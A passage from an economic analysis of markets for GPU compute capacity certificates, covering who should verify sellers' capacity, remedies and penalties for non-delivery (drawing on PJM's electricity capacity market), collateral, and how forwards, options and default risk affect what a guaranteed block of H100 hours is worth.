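| Chips the issuer owns | | 1,000 |
| Hall without power | 200 | 800 |
| Contract with the AI lab | 320 | 480 |
| Spare servers for breakdowns | 96 | 384 |

The verifier would therefore let the issuer sell six certificates. An issuer that ignored all these deductions could have sold 15.

Like PJM's old method, the calculation wrongly treats failures as independent. If the cooling system stops, all 100 servers stop, including the spares, so adding spares in the same hall doesn't solve the problem. A second site with its own power supply would help, much as a second fuel raises a gas turbine's rating from 59% to 76%. If the issuer has only one site, the verifier should publish how often the whole site has shut down, because the 0.02% leaves out that risk to the six certificates.

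The verifier would also have much less history to use. PJM's records of plant performance go back to 2012, while many neoclouds have run AI chips for only a few years and a new one has no record. A new provider could start with a cautious rating based on the records of similar companies and earn a better one. Those records would have to include failures that providers now have little reason to report.

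### Who should do the checking

PJM runs the grid, so it can see how much power each plant supplies. Nobody in compute has a comparable view, because each possible verifier sees only part of what the cloud companies' chips are doing.

| Verifier | Access | Independence | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | All machines and contracts | None | Low | Seller |
| Buyer | Its own contract, and its machines after delivery | High | High for a single order | Buyer |
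| Exchange | Whatever it requires from sellers before they can list | Partial, since it earns fees from sales | Moderate, spread over all trades | Traders, through fees |
| Auditor | Contracts and booking records, in confidence | Weak if the seller chooses it | High per visit, spread over many certificates | Usually the seller |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | High, but open to lobbying | High to set up | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry |

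The buyer has the strongest motive to check the issuer's capacity but cannot afford to do it. Suppose an audit of the issuer's buildings, contracts and bookings costs $50,000 a quarter. Paying for it alone would add 36% to the startup's $138,240 bill. Splitting the cost across the 18 certificates that the issuer could sell in a quarter would add about $2,800 to each, or 2%.

The most practical arrangement is for the exchange to choose the auditor and pay it from trading fees. The exchange could then replace a careless auditor, but a seller couldn't drop one for giving it a low rating. An exchange that needs sellers might still press for generous ratings, so the auditor should publish its method and how often the sellers it rated failed to deliver. The exchange should also run the registry, because it can remove a seller that hides a contract.

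A regulator would be better placed to compel disclosure, but the CFTC oversees futures trading, not cloud companies' booking records. Friedman's division of labour for commodities gives regulators a narrower role. They write rules that use a measurement defined by the standards agency NIST, and exchanges build the market.

### The objection that disclosure reveals trade secrets

Providers can reasonably object that a list of commitments would show rivals who their customers are and when their contracts end. Buyers who knew that the issuer had 480 unsold chips for March would also bargain harder. Publishing only a total doesn't always help, because if the issuer has one large customer, the total reveals that customer's order.

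The objection is weaker for construction, because rivals can already get satellite images and permit filings, and SemiAnalysis sells analysis of them. A grid agreement may contain prices, but the verifier needs only the amount of power and the connection date.

The simplest way to handle commitments is to show the contracts to the auditor in confidence and publish only how many certificates the issuer may sell. PJM similarly publishes totals by area and type of plant without listing each owner's offers. Publishing a limit of six certificates would still reveal something about the issuer's other business, but much less than the contracts would.

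A provider that doesn't trust the auditor could use cryptography instead. It would give each customer a sealed code for the size and dates of their contract, then prove that the contracts behind all the codes add up to no more chips than it has. Customers could check that their own codes were in the total without seeing anyone else's. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, studies a harder version of the problem, in which states fear that proving they comply with a treaty will expose their secrets. It concludes that states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years without exposing those secrets, if they invested seriously in special hardware and a jointly checked data centre.

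That would be excessive for a market in one-month certificates. A proof of the total also covers only the contracts that the provider includes, a weakness similar to the one Qingdao's lenders faced. A customer that never asked for a code would not notice that its contract was missing, so an auditor would still have to compare the total with the provider's bank receipts and with the number of chips in use.

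## What a seller owes when capacity falls short

An issuer that keeps 96 chips spare will still fail to deliver in full to some of its buyers. Suppose two of the startup's eight servers break down and the issuer takes five days to replace them. The startup is short 16 chips for 120 hours, or 1,920 GPU-hours. It paid $5,760 for those hours. If the market price has since risen to $5 per GPU-hour, buying them elsewhere would cost $9,600.

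The larger loss may be on the chips that still work. Sixteen chips in another company's data centre cannot join the startup's cluster, so if the training run needs all 64, the other 48 sit idle for five days. That wastes another $17,280 and brings the loss to $23,040. To keep the run going, the startup would have to rent 64 chips together somewhere else, for $38,400 at the new price. The loss is smaller if the software can spread the job over 48 chips, or if the startup is allowed to rent out the idle ones.

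What the issuer owes depends on which of these losses the contract counts.

| Remedy | What the startup receives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit | $10,368 off later bills | 30% of the month's charge for the two broken servers |
| Refund | $5,760 in cash | The price paid for the missing hours |
| Replacement cost | $9,600 in cash | The market price of the missing hours |
| Agreed damages | $23,040 in cash | $12 per missing hour, fixed in the contract |
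| Exclusion | Nothing | The issuer may no longer sell on the exchange |

The agreed damages of $12 an hour happen to equal the startup's full loss. Each missing chip idles three others, so every missing chip-hour wastes four chip-hours that cost $3 each.

### Credits and refunds

A service credit is a discount on a later bill, given when a provider misses its promised uptime, the share of the month in which a machine works. In 2024, Nebius' *Service Level for Compute Cloud* set the credit at 10% of the fee for uptime below 99.5%, 15% below 99% and 30% below 95%. The startup's two broken servers worked for 83% of the month, so it would get back 30% of their $34,560 charge. For a single ordinary machine, AWS credits 100% once uptime falls below 95%, according to Spheron, which also rents out GPUs. A 100% credit would be six times what the startup paid for the missing hours.

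These credits are worth less than their face value, because the startup can spend them only by renting from the same provider again. A company that needed one training run may never do so. Nebius also measures uptime separately for each machine, so the startup would get no credits for the six working servers, even though their chips sit idle. It could not claim that loss another way if its contract resembled the neocloud Voltage Park's *Service Level Agreements*, which makes credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for missed uptime.

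Marketplaces are more willing to pay cash. Under SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), a customer must claim a refund for downtime by the seventh day after the month ends or lose the claim. The company investigates and decides within 60 days. It excludes liability for consequential losses, which would probably include the 48 idle chips.

Compute Exchange, which puts every provider under a single contract, advertises "Money Back, Not Credits". The startup might be better off with $5,760 in cash than $10,368 in credit, since it could spend the cash with any provider. But the exchange's slides include no formula for the refund.

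Even a prompt refund leaves the startup $3,840 short of the cost of replacing the missing hours. Paying the replacement cost closes that gap, but the buyer and seller may argue over which market price applies. Agreed damages avoid that argument because the sum is set before the sale. However, American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that punishes the seller instead of estimating the buyer's loss. The startup could defend $12 an hour by showing in advance how many other chips would sit idle for each missing one.

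### When breaking the promise pays

If a refund is all the issuer owes, it gains by defaulting whenever prices rise. Suppose the startup has paid $3 an hour in advance and the market price reaches $6. The issuer keeps $3 if it delivers. If it rents the hour to somebody else instead, it collects $9 in total and keeps $6 after refunding the startup. Over the whole certificate, defaulting would earn it an extra $138,240. Advance payment is common enough for this to matter. Neoclouds sometimes demand up to 100% of a one-year contract's value before it starts, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*.

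Let D be everything the issuer must pay per hour if the startup proves the default, including the refund, and let q be the chance that it does. Defaulting does not pay if

3 + 6 − q × D ≤ 3, which means q × D ≥ 6

The damages multiplied by the chance of detection must therefore be at least the market price. The original $3 cancels out because the issuer keeps it whether or not it delivers. Damages equal to the replacement cost are enough if detection is certain, but they must be at least $12 if the chance of detection is 50%.

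The startup would notice that two servers were missing, but it might not notice a chip running slightly slowly. If the issuer rented the missing servers to another customer and claimed they had broken down, the startup could hardly disprove it. A refund that is due whatever the cause cuts the issuer's gain from this lie to $3 an hour. If the issuer has a 50% chance of being caught, deterring it takes $6 in damages on top of the refund, or $9 in all instead of $12. An excuse could reasonably release the issuer from damages, but it should never release it from the refund.

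D-PIN applies the same reasoning to sellers who overstate their capacity. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, the no-arbitrage condition, under which overstating brings no profit, is

p × q × Λ ≥ ξ × S × u × T

The right side is the seller's gain, where S is its true capacity, ξ is the fraction by which it overstates that capacity, u is the hourly price and T is the length of the billing period. On the left, p is the chance of a check during the period, q is the chance that the check exposes the seller, and Λ (lambda) is what the seller loses if exposed. The product p × q corresponds to the detection odds in the startup's case, and Λ to the damages.

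The paper applies the condition to D-PIN's ten servers in Shanghai, which it assumes would earn about 2,400 yuan a day. A seller that overstated their capacity by 20% would gain about 480 yuan a day. If a seller that was caught were permanently excluded, costing it a year's revenue, and each check had a 90% chance of catching it, D-PIN would need to check about once every four and a half years. If the seller could lose only a deposit of 1,000 to 10,000 yuan, D-PIN would have to check every 2 to 19 days, depending on the size of the deposit.

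The calculation overstates the cost of exclusion to the seller, and therefore how well it deters default. An excluded seller still owns its servers and can rent them out elsewhere, so it loses only the difference between D-PIN's price and the next best offer. That difference may be zero in a shortage, when defaulting is most tempting. Exclusion also works only if a banned seller cannot return under another name. D-PIN takes no deposit and relies on identity checks at admission, which the paper says need further testing in use.

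### Excuses

Most contracts excuse some failures, either through a force majeure clause, like the one Oracle invoked in New Mexico, or by allowing time for maintenance. The agreement for NVIDIA's own cloud services excludes problems caused by factors outside NVIDIA's "reasonable control" and requires customers to file claims within two months of an incident.

Broad excuses weaken deterrence because they lower q. If an issuer could pass off half its defaults as force majeure, damages would have to double to have the same effect. An issuer can also prepare for many events it does not control, for example by buying generators in case of a power cut.

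PJM excuses a power plant that fails in an emergency only if the plant was out of service for work PJM had approved beforehand, or if PJM chose not to run it. These two exceptions appear in *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023), a decision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves PJM's rules. Severe cold is no excuse, because the plant's owner was paid to be ready for it.

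A compute certificate could excuse the issuer from paying damages for maintenance hours listed in the certificate before the sale, or when the buyer was not ready to use the machines. The issuer would still owe damages if its cooling system broke. If a war or a government seizure of the chips prevented delivery, a refund without damages seems fair.

### Collateral and guarantee pools

Damages deter only a seller that can pay them. A neocloud that has already spent the startup's $138,240 and is close to bankruptcy has little to lose by promising $12 an hour. An exchange can guard against this by holding collateral, meaning money or other assets it may take if the issuer defaults.

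Full collateral would be expensive. At $12 for each of 46,080 hours, the issuer could owe up to $552,960 on the startup's certificate, four times the sale price. If the issuer could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, locking it up for three months would cost $13,824, a tenth of the sale price. An exchange could reduce this cost by holding the startup's payment until delivery, which would at least protect the refund.

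Margin is collateral whose required amount changes with the market price. When the certificate is sold at $3, replacing every hour would cost $138,240. If the price rises to $6, it would cost $276,480, and the exchange would ask the issuer for more collateral. An issuer that could not pay would be found out weeks before the start date, while the startup still had time to find another cluster. Margin has an advantage over a fixed deposit, which stays the same while a rising price makes default more tempting.

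A guarantee pool spreads the remaining risk among many sellers. The fullest design for compute is in *Commodification of Compute* (Kristensen, Wender and Anthony, 2024), from Symmetric Research, a company that wants to build a Global Compute Exchange. The central role belongs to guarantors, firms that vouch for the traders they bring to the exchange. Before each trade, the guarantor checks that its customer has enough collateral, which it must keep separate from its own money. As delivery nears, the guarantor may ask a seller to prove that it can deliver, and can close the seller's position if it cannot.

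If a seller still fails, the exchange takes some of the seller's staked tokens, the digital assets it has pledged, and compensates the buyer. A guarantor may lose its own collateral if its customer's does not cover the loss. An insurance fund covers losses that the guarantors cannot. Each guarantor pays into the fund according to its risk, the exchange also contributes, and outsiders can add money in return for a yield. Suppose the startup's issuer had posted $200,000 and then failed completely with the price at $6. The guarantor would pay the next $76,480, and the insurance fund would pay only if the guarantor could not cover that amount.

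The order of payment is sensible, because it gives each guarantor a reason to turn away weak sellers. The choice of collateral is worse, because sellers may pledge the exchange's own token. Its price would probably fall if many sellers defaulted at once, so the collateral would lose value when buyers needed it. Kristensen and colleagues also want to destroy some of the tokens taken from failing sellers to support the token's price, but destroyed tokens can't be used to compensate anyone.

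A pool of money also doesn't increase the supply of GPUs. Sellers are likely to default together when prices jump, so the startup might receive $276,480 and find no cluster to rent. By early 2026, providers had no on-demand GPUs left.

### How PJM penalises absent plants

PJM has run a similar system for years, involving far larger sums. During declared emergencies, it measures the output of each plant in its capacity market over short intervals. Plants that produce less than expected pay a penalty, and PJM shares the money among plants that produce more than expected.

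Flamm (2026), in *2026/27 RPM Delivery Year Settlement Updates*, sets out the hourly rate:

penalty per missing megawatt-hour = yearly net cost of a new plant, per megawatt ÷ 30

The net cost is what it costs to build and run a new plant, minus what the plant would earn from selling electricity. An owner whose plant misses 30 emergency hours in a year therefore pays roughly the yearly net cost of replacing it. The figure used to vary by area, but since June 2026 PJM has used a single figure for its whole region, a change FERC approved in *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2025).

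When a severe storm hit in December 2022, the net cost was about $90,000 per megawatt, so the penalty was around $3,000 per megawatt for each hour missed. The auction had paid plants only $18,250 per megawatt for the whole year, so a plant that missed about six hours owed a full year's payment in penalties.

PJM is more lenient when a shortfall arises because it lowered a plant's accreditation between the auction and the delivery year. The owner owes the auction price for the megawatts it can no longer supply, which amounts to a refund. This is reasonable because the plant itself may not have changed.

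PJM has since lowered its cap on the total penalty. The old cap was one and a half times the net cost, or $135,000 per megawatt in 2022/23, more than seven years of auction payments at that year's price. PJM argued that this risk could keep willing sellers out of the market when prices were low (FERC, 2024). It wanted a cap of one and a half times the auction price instead.

Several power companies and public interest groups objected. Constellation, a large plant owner, calculated that in 2024/25 a plant would reach the new cap after 4.4 emergency hours, compared with 45 under the old rule. PJM's year begins in June, so a plant could reach the cap in the summer and face little further penalty in the winter. PJM replied that the hourly rate would stay the same and that high electricity prices in an emergency would still reward plants that ran. FERC approved the new cap. The new cap also rises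 with the auction price. At the $325 a day that PJM will pay for 2028/29, it comes to about $178,000 per megawatt, more than the old cap in 2022/23.

The dispute continues. In February 2026, PJM's independent market monitor complained to FERC that the penalties undermine reliability and proposed basing them on capacity revenue, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Monitor Petitions FERC to Change Capacity Performance Penalty Calculation* (2026).

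Customers whom PJM pays to cut their electricity use offer some evidence that penalties matter. In tests for 2024/25 they cut 103% of what they had promised, but when PJM called on them in the summer of 2025 they cut only 67%, according to FERC (2026). Outside formal emergencies, they faced no penalty except for failing a test. From 2028/29 they will pay half the normal penalty rate for falling short in such cases. The tests may also have been too easy, so the gap doesn't prove that the missing penalty was the cause. Either way, a compute cluster that passes its acceptance tests may do worse when the issuer has other uses for the chips.

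The new rule also changes who gets the money when these customers fall short as a group. Those who did more than they promised are rewarded first, and the rest goes to the electricity suppliers that paid for the capacity. A compute exchange should pay the startup first, because the startup bears the loss.

### After the December 2022 storm

On 23 and 24 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, temperatures dropped suddenly just as demand for electricity rose. PJM unexpectedly lost more than 23% of its generating capacity, according to Hale (2023). It charged the unavailable plants about $1.8 billion.

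Their owners filed 15 complaints with FERC. Some owners argued that PJM had misjudged demand or had not followed its own procedure for declaring an emergency. Nautilus Power, owned by the Carlyle Group, said PJM hadn't needed two of its plants in some of the hours PJM was charging it for, Utility Dive reported. Hogan, an adviser at the Regulatory Assistance Project, responded that such owners had collected hundreds of millions of dollars a year to be reliable. He thought they owed the money even if their excuses were valid.

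FERC pushed the parties towards a settlement, and in December 2023 it approved one that cut the penalties by 31.7%, to about $1.23 billion. An owner that failed to pay the reduced penalty would owe the original amount. Because penalties fund the bonuses for plants that ran well, those bonuses fell by the same amount, as Utility Dive noted. Constellation was owed large bonuses but supported the deal because it ended the uncertainty.

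The plants that fell short had earned $2.17 billion from the year's capacity auctions, according to a PJM report cited in the 2024 order. As a group, they kept about $940 million of it after the settlement, even though they had failed in the emergency that the payments were meant to cover.

By August 2023, PJM had billed $1.38 billion and collected all but $57.9 million (4.2%) of it (PJM, 2023). It held back 20% of the bonuses in the meantime.

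The best-known failure to pay was Lincoln Power's, another Carlyle subsidiary. PJM charged two of Lincoln Power's gas plants nearly $39 million, according to Good (2023). In February 2023, PJM demanded millions of dollars in collateral from the plants, but after negotiations it withheld $350,000 a week from their income instead, BNN Bloomberg reported. At that rate, the debt would have taken more than two years to clear. Scherling (2023) told PJM's members in *Agreement Between PJM and Lincoln Power, L.L.C., et al* that Lincoln Power and seven affiliates had filed for bankruptcy on 31 March. In May the company asked the court to approve a $42.8 million settlement with PJM. A compute exchange would do better to collect collateral when the certificate is sold, because a seller that has failed to deliver has just lost money.

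### Whether small providers could survive the penalties

Penalties high enough to deter could ruin a small provider through bad luck alone. The issuer with 800 running chips in one data centre may sell six certificates a month, for a total of $829,440. If its cooling fails for five days, all 384 promised chips stop, and it falls short by 46,080 chip-hours. At $12 per chip-hour, it owes $552,960, or two thirds of the month's income from certificates. A company with ten such sites would have these failures ten times as often, but each would cost it less than 7% of its monthly certificate income. Both companies lose the same share of income on average, but only the small one is likely to go bankrupt.

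PJM's experience does not show how many sellers would leave. Public interest groups opposing the lower cap pointed out that 31 gigawatts of new gas plants had opened since 2015 under the harsher rule, so the rule had hardly stopped investment. But those plants also earn money by selling electricity, and a power company that can finance a gas plant is larger and less fragile than a neocloud with one site and no reserves.

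Copying PJM's cap would protect small issuers, but it would not deter default whenever the market price rose more than 50% above the sale price, as H100 rents did within a single month in the spring of 2026. For the startup's certificate, the cap of one and a half times the sale price would be $207,360, or $4.50 an hour. An issuer that rented the chips to somebody else at $6 an hour would collect $276,480 and, after paying the maximum penalty, be $69,120 better off than if it had delivered.

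A better arrangement would treat breakdowns differently from cases where the issuer rented the promised chips to another customer. For a breakdown, the issuer would owe the cost of replacement, up to a cap that a small company could insure against. For renting out the chips, it would owe full damages without a cap and lose its place on the exchange. The issuer would try to pass off a rental as a breakdown, so the exchange's auditor would need the booking records and the chips' logs for the missing hours, which should not show a supposedly broken server drawing full power.

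Small issuers would still need help with collateral, since six certificates at full coverage would tie up $3.3 million. A guarantee pool could require less collateral from an issuer with a good delivery record and more from a new one, or let the new issuer start with a single certificate. That would favour established companies at first, but an issuer with one site and no record is also the most likely to leave the startup without its chips.

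## What a guarantee is worth

An issuer has to recover the cost of its collateral, audits and spare chips from the price of the certificate. The startup should pay no more than the certificate is worth to it, which depends mainly on what 64 H100s will cost to rent in March, and nobody knows that in December. Wheat buyers don't know the March price either, but today's price is a good guide to it because merchants can store wheat.

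### Why storage cannot fix the price

Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne in December, and interest and silo rent until March come to $6. If somebody offers $220 for March wheat, a merchant can buy wheat now, store it and make a certain profit of $14. Merchants would keep doing this until the offers fell to about $206, so

forward price = spot price + cost of holding the goods until delivery

The rule is looser in the other direction, since a mill that needs wheat every day won't sell its stock just because wheat for March delivery is cheap.

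A trader cannot store compute for later delivery, because an H100-hour rented in December is gone by March. In *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese news article from August 2026, 杨 notes that a recent study of AI compute pricing rejected the usual pricing rule for this reason. The study is probably *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, a July 2026 paper by Federico Bandi, which cites the best-known model of electricity forward prices.

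The trader could buy chips, which can be stored. But *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) puts the price of an H100 before the 2023 shortage at about $25,000, so 64 of them would cost $1.6 million, and they would still need a data centre. Such purchases tie the price of a chip to all the rent it will earn over its life, but they do little to set the rent for March.

### Expected price plus a premium

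Electricity is just as hard to store, and economists have studied its forward prices for decades. *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026) explains that most of them rely on "hedging pressure", meaning how badly buyers and sellers want to fix a price in advance. Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon published the most influential model in 2002. Its rule is

forward price = expected spot price + risk premium

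The expected spot price is the average of the possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. The premium can be positive or negative, depending on whether buyers or sellers are more eager to avoid price surprises.

In the model, power retailers buy at the wholesale price and sell to households at a fixed price. Ordinary price swings do them little harm, because they also sell more power at a profit on busy days. Generators are then keener than retailers to lock in a price, and will accept a little less than they expect to earn otherwise. But if the wholesale price sometimes jumps far above the household price, retailers lose money on every unit they sell during the spike, and will pay extra to lock in a price. The premium for a locked-in price therefore falls as prices become more variable and rises as spikes become more likely.

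Later evidence fits the idea that the side more eager to hedge pays the premium. A study of Nordic and German-Austrian electricity futures found that holders earned a premium when generators did most of the hedging. The premium shrank and sometimes turned negative once retailers began to buy. Research on California found that market power also affected the premium, which matters for compute because a few companies own most of the chips.

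Xing argues that the electricity model applies directly to AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers bill for AI services. The model needs some adjustment for the startup, which lacks the retailers' natural protection because it doesn't earn more when chips are expensive. Suppose the March rent will be either $2 or $6 an hour, with equal odds. The expected price is $4 and the expected bill is $184,320, but the actual bill will be either $92,160 or $276,480. A startup with $200,000 to spend cannot train its model at $6, so it might agree now to pay $4.20. A neocloud with loans to repay might accept $3.80 to avoid the risk of getting only $2. The forward price would settle between $3.80 and $4.20.

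Compute prices don't yet show whether buyers or sellers want certainty more. *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* (Smalera, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data in which the price of one-year contracts rose about 38% over six months while listed spot prices fell about 28%. Buyers may have been paying more for certainty, or they may have expected rents to rise again. There are too few years of prices to reliably tell these explanations apart.

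### A prepaid block and an option

A prepaid block gives the startup the machines whatever the rent turns out to be. With $2 and $6 equally likely and no risk premium, it is worth

½ × $2 + ½ × $6 = $4 per GPU-hour

The price at which an option lets its holder buy is called the strike. With a strike of $3, the startup would ignore the option if the rent were $2 and save $3 an hour if the rent were $6. The option is worth

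½ × $0 + ½ × $3 = $1.50 per GPU-hour

For the whole cluster, the block is worth $184,320 and the option $69,120. At those prices, each way of getting the chips costs the same on average, but some bills vary more than others.

| Purchase | Total cost if the rent is $2 | Total cost if the rent is $6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent in March | $92,160 | $276,480 | $184,320 |
| Option with a $3 strike | $161,280 | $207,360 | $184,320 |
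| Prepaid block | $184,320 | $184,320 | $184,320 |

The option is safer if the startup might cancel its training run and cannot resell its claim. Cancelling would then cost it $69,120 with the option and $184,320 with the block. If the startup can resell, the block is less risky, because the startup can recover the March rent from another buyer.

The issuer may reasonably accept less than $4 for the block because it gets the money three months early. Many smaller operators pay double-digit interest rates, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*. At 12% a year, $4 in March is worth about $3.88 in December. Interest alone doesn't explain a price of $3, which would suggest that the issuer expects lower rents than the startup does or badly needs the cash.

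Greater uncertainty about rents raises the value of the option but not of the block. If the possible rents were $1 and $7, the block would still be worth $4, but the option would rise to $2, because its holder gains from the higher rent and can let the option lapse at the lower one. An option seller therefore has to estimate how far rents might move, as well as their average.

Options on compute are hard to price. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200's spot price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Suppose that just before the rise, a seller had offered a six-week option to rent at $3 an hour. Black's formula, the standard one for options on forward prices, would have valued it at less than a cent an hour, assuming a forward price of $2.31 and yearly volatility of 35%. The buyer would have gained $1.95 an hour. The 35% comes from an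 estimate for H100s, and B200 prices may normally be more volatile. But the formula also assumes that prices move smoothly, while Tunguz found that jumps in B200 rents coincided with or followed major model releases. A careful seller would therefore charge much more than the formula suggests.

Chip owners may want the opposite option, which pays out when prices fall. At the same odds, the right to sell H100 time at $3 is worth 50 cents an hour, because it gains $1 if the rent is $2. Nvidia offered something similar in mid-2026, when it built a $500 billion financing package around a guarantee that older chips would keep their resale value, according to McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026) in *Agora*. For buyers, Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the startup Liquid Compute has applied to open an American exchange for compute futures and options.

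### Sellers who fail when prices are high

The $4 value assumes that the issuer always delivers. Suppose that it defaults in one in ten of the cases where the rent reaches $6, because another customer will pay more. Delivery fails 5% of the time, but the block's value falls to

½ × $2 + ½ × 0.9 × $6 = $3.70

The loss is 7.5%, not 5%, because the startup misses hours when they are worth most. In general, the loss equals the chance of failure multiplied by the rent when the issuer fails. The table compares three issuers, each with a 5% chance of failing to deliver.

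| When the issuer fails | Value of the block | Loss | Value of the option | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten of the $2 cases | $3.90 | 2.5% | $1.50 | None |
| One in 20 of all cases | $3.80 | 5% | $1.425 | 5% |
| One in ten of the $6 cases | $3.70 | 7.5% | $1.35 | 10% |

The timing matters even more for the option, because the holder uses it only when the rent is high. A provider's overall delivery rate is therefore a poor guide to the value of its promises. A buyer also needs the delivery rate during months of shortage.

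If the issuer refunds the purchase price whenever it defaults, the block is worth about $3.89. If it instead pays the full cost of replacement, the value returns to $4.

The same calculation gives a value for verification. If checks and penalties cut the issuer's defaults from 10% of the $6 cases to 1%, the block's value rises from $3.70 to $3.97. That increase is worth about $12,400 on the startup's certificate, more than four times the $2,800 that a share of a quarterly audit might cost.

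### Estimating the risk from bond prices

No public record shows how often compute sellers default, so a buyer has to find the odds elsewhere. In *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts*, Cao and Huang take them from bond prices. They value a contract signed in late 2024 for one H100-hour in late 2026, using

price = chance that the seller survives × value of the hour + expected recovery − expected outages

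The H100 hour is worth an estimated $1.49. The estimate starts from a rent of $2.58 and assumes that it falls by 25% a year while the chip is in mid-life and 20% a year once it is older. It puts the chance that the H100 will still be in mid-life in late 2026 at 84%.

CoreWeave supplies the default risk. Its bonds paid about 4.5 percentage points more than safe ones, and holders of such bonds typically recover about 35% of their money when the borrower fails. To compensate for a 65% loss, that extra yield implies about a 7% chance of default each year, or an 87% chance of surviving for two years. The expected recovery from a bankrupt CoreWeave adds 12 cents and ordinary outages subtract 4 cents, so

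0.869 × $1.49 + $0.12 − $0.04 ≈ $1.37

CoreWeave's credit risk therefore lowers the price by about 8%. The method seems sound because bondholders lose money if they misjudge the risk, but two of its results are doubtful.

Cao and Huang value a contract with Applied Digital, a former bitcoin miner, at $1.43, more than a CoreWeave contract, although Applied Digital's bonds imply nearly twice the yearly risk of default. Those bonds are secured on the company's assets, so bondholders would recover about 55% in a default, and Cao and Huang assume compute customers would recover the same share. But customers who pay in advance normally have no such security and would rank behind the bondholders. At the 35% recovery rate used for CoreWeave, the Applied Digital contract would be worth about $1.32, less than CoreWeave's.

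The rent forecast was also much too low. Al Bayan reports that Silicon Data put the H100 at $2.77 in October 2026, 86% above the $1.49 forecast. Part of the gap may come from different mixes of sellers. Cao and Huang say that their method predicts the shape of the price curve rather than its level, and it did well for the older A100, forecasting a fall from $3.00 in early 2023 to $1.53 in early 2026, when the actual rent was $1.62. But the method assumes a steady decline tied to new chip generations, so it cannot account for a shortage like the one in 2026. An error as large as the H100's matters far more than 12 cents of credit risk.

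Cao and Huang also assume that sellers fail more often when rents are low, whereas the startup's issuer would fail more often when rents are high. A glut of chips cuts a neocloud's income and makes its loans harder to renew. They cite Compute North and Core Scientific, two bitcoin miners that had begun moving into compute and went bankrupt in 2022. Both assumptions can hold at once, because low rents cause bankruptcies while high rents tempt solvent sellers to break their promises. Bond prices reflect only the risk of bankruptcy, so a buyer who relies on them will overlook the risk of a broken promise, which costs the buyer more.

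Spreading an order across several sellers may not help much either. In *Pricing Portfolios of Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), Cao and Huang point out that one shock, such as a loss of funding or a new regulation, can bring down several sellers at once. Lenders who have just lost money on one neocloud may refuse to renew another's loans. Certificates from eight different neoclouds could therefore nearly all fail together.

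### How much certainty a hedge provides

Xing's simulation is the main attempt to measure how much futures would steady a buyer's costs. It covers the price of AI tokens, not GPU-hours, and no exchange offered the futures it describes. Xing generated 10,000 price paths over three years. In each, prices fall by about 30% a year and drift back towards that trend after a shock. They also vary by about 40% a year and jump about three times a year, usually upwards. In about 15% of the paths, the price more than doubled at least once.

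Xing then compared a company that buys tokens at the market price with one that also holds futures. In the main scenario, the price paid over 12 months varied less with futures, with its standard deviation falling 64%, from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens. Across three scenarios, Xing reports falls of 62% to 78%.

Xing's headline range doesn't match the scenario results. For each scenario, Xing gives a "hedge efficiency", defined as the cut in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The figures are 87%, 91% and 78%, which convert to falls in standard deviation of 64%, 70% and 53%. On those figures, futures would still help considerably, but less than the headline range suggests.

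The inputs are also assumptions. Xing acknowledges that token prices have so far mostly fallen, and the simulated shocks are guesses about a market that does not yet exist. The answer also depends heavily on how closely the futures follow the price the buyer pays. In Xing's formula, the share of variance removed equals the square of the correlation between the two prices. With a correlation of 0.85, futures would remove 72% of the variance but only 47% of the standard deviation. That would reduce the standard deviation of the startup's bill from $92,160 to about $48,500. A prepaid block would reduce it to zero if the issuer delivers.

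A reservation can make a buyer's costs steadier without making them lower, though it often does both. *TokenBank* makes this distinction in its review of earlier research on cloud contracts. A provider may offer a discount because a long commitment saves it the trouble of finding customers, or it may charge a premium for taking on the risk of rising prices. A reservation's price combines the discount and the premium, so it can be below the spot price in a glut and above it in a shortage.

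### Charging for use instead of time

All these methods put a price on an hour, although two customers can use the same hour very differently. McDougall and colleagues, two of whom work at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and one at both the university and Nvidia, propose charging for what a job consumes. Agora, their billing system, reads three counters that Nvidia's chips already provide, which measure arithmetic, memory traffic and traffic between chips. The bill is

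bill = hours × (fixed charge + charge for each resource used)

The fixed charge is 25% of the normal hourly price. Average use of each of the three resources adds another 25%, so an average job costs the normal price. A job that uses twice the average memory traffic but is otherwise average costs 125%. No job costs more than 150%.

The measurements covered 321 jobs on one server with eight B200 chips. All the jobs used trained models to answer requests. Depending on the resource, a job at the 95th percentile of use consumed up to 45 times as much as one at the 5th. Processing 32 requests together instead of 4 raised Llama-3-70B's typical bill from 81% to 147% of the flat price.

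To test whether providers would gain, the researchers simulated thousands of markets with different customers. In the 1,197 markets where they assumed that the only new demand came from customers the flat price had excluded, the provider's revenue typically fell by 1.8%, and it rose in only 32%. Providers gained in 86% of the markets where they already served 15% to 30% of potential customers, and in 10% of those where they served more than 60%. A small provider can attract light users with lower bills, while a large one has few left to attract. The simulation assumes that the provider has spare chips for the newcomers, but few providers had any in early 2026.

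Agora's method suits casual rental better than guaranteed access. If the startup held its 64 chips for a month without using them, it would pay only $34,560, although the provider could have rented them out for $138,240. The method resembles an option, with the fixed charge as the price of holding capacity and the usage charge as the strike price. But in a shortage, the fixed charge would have to be close to the full rent. McDougall and colleagues accept that the case for their system is weaker for dedicated machines and that large buyers negotiate their own deals.

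### Posted prices

Most compute sellers post a price, as AWS did when it raised its rates three times in 2026. A posted price is easy to budget for but is of little use to the startup if nothing is available at that price. When SemiAnalysis looked for the startup's quantity, 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Sellers then choose customers by other means, such as long commitments or personal contacts. Buyers often go through informal brokers who advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram, according to Hindustan Times, and pay unpublished prices.

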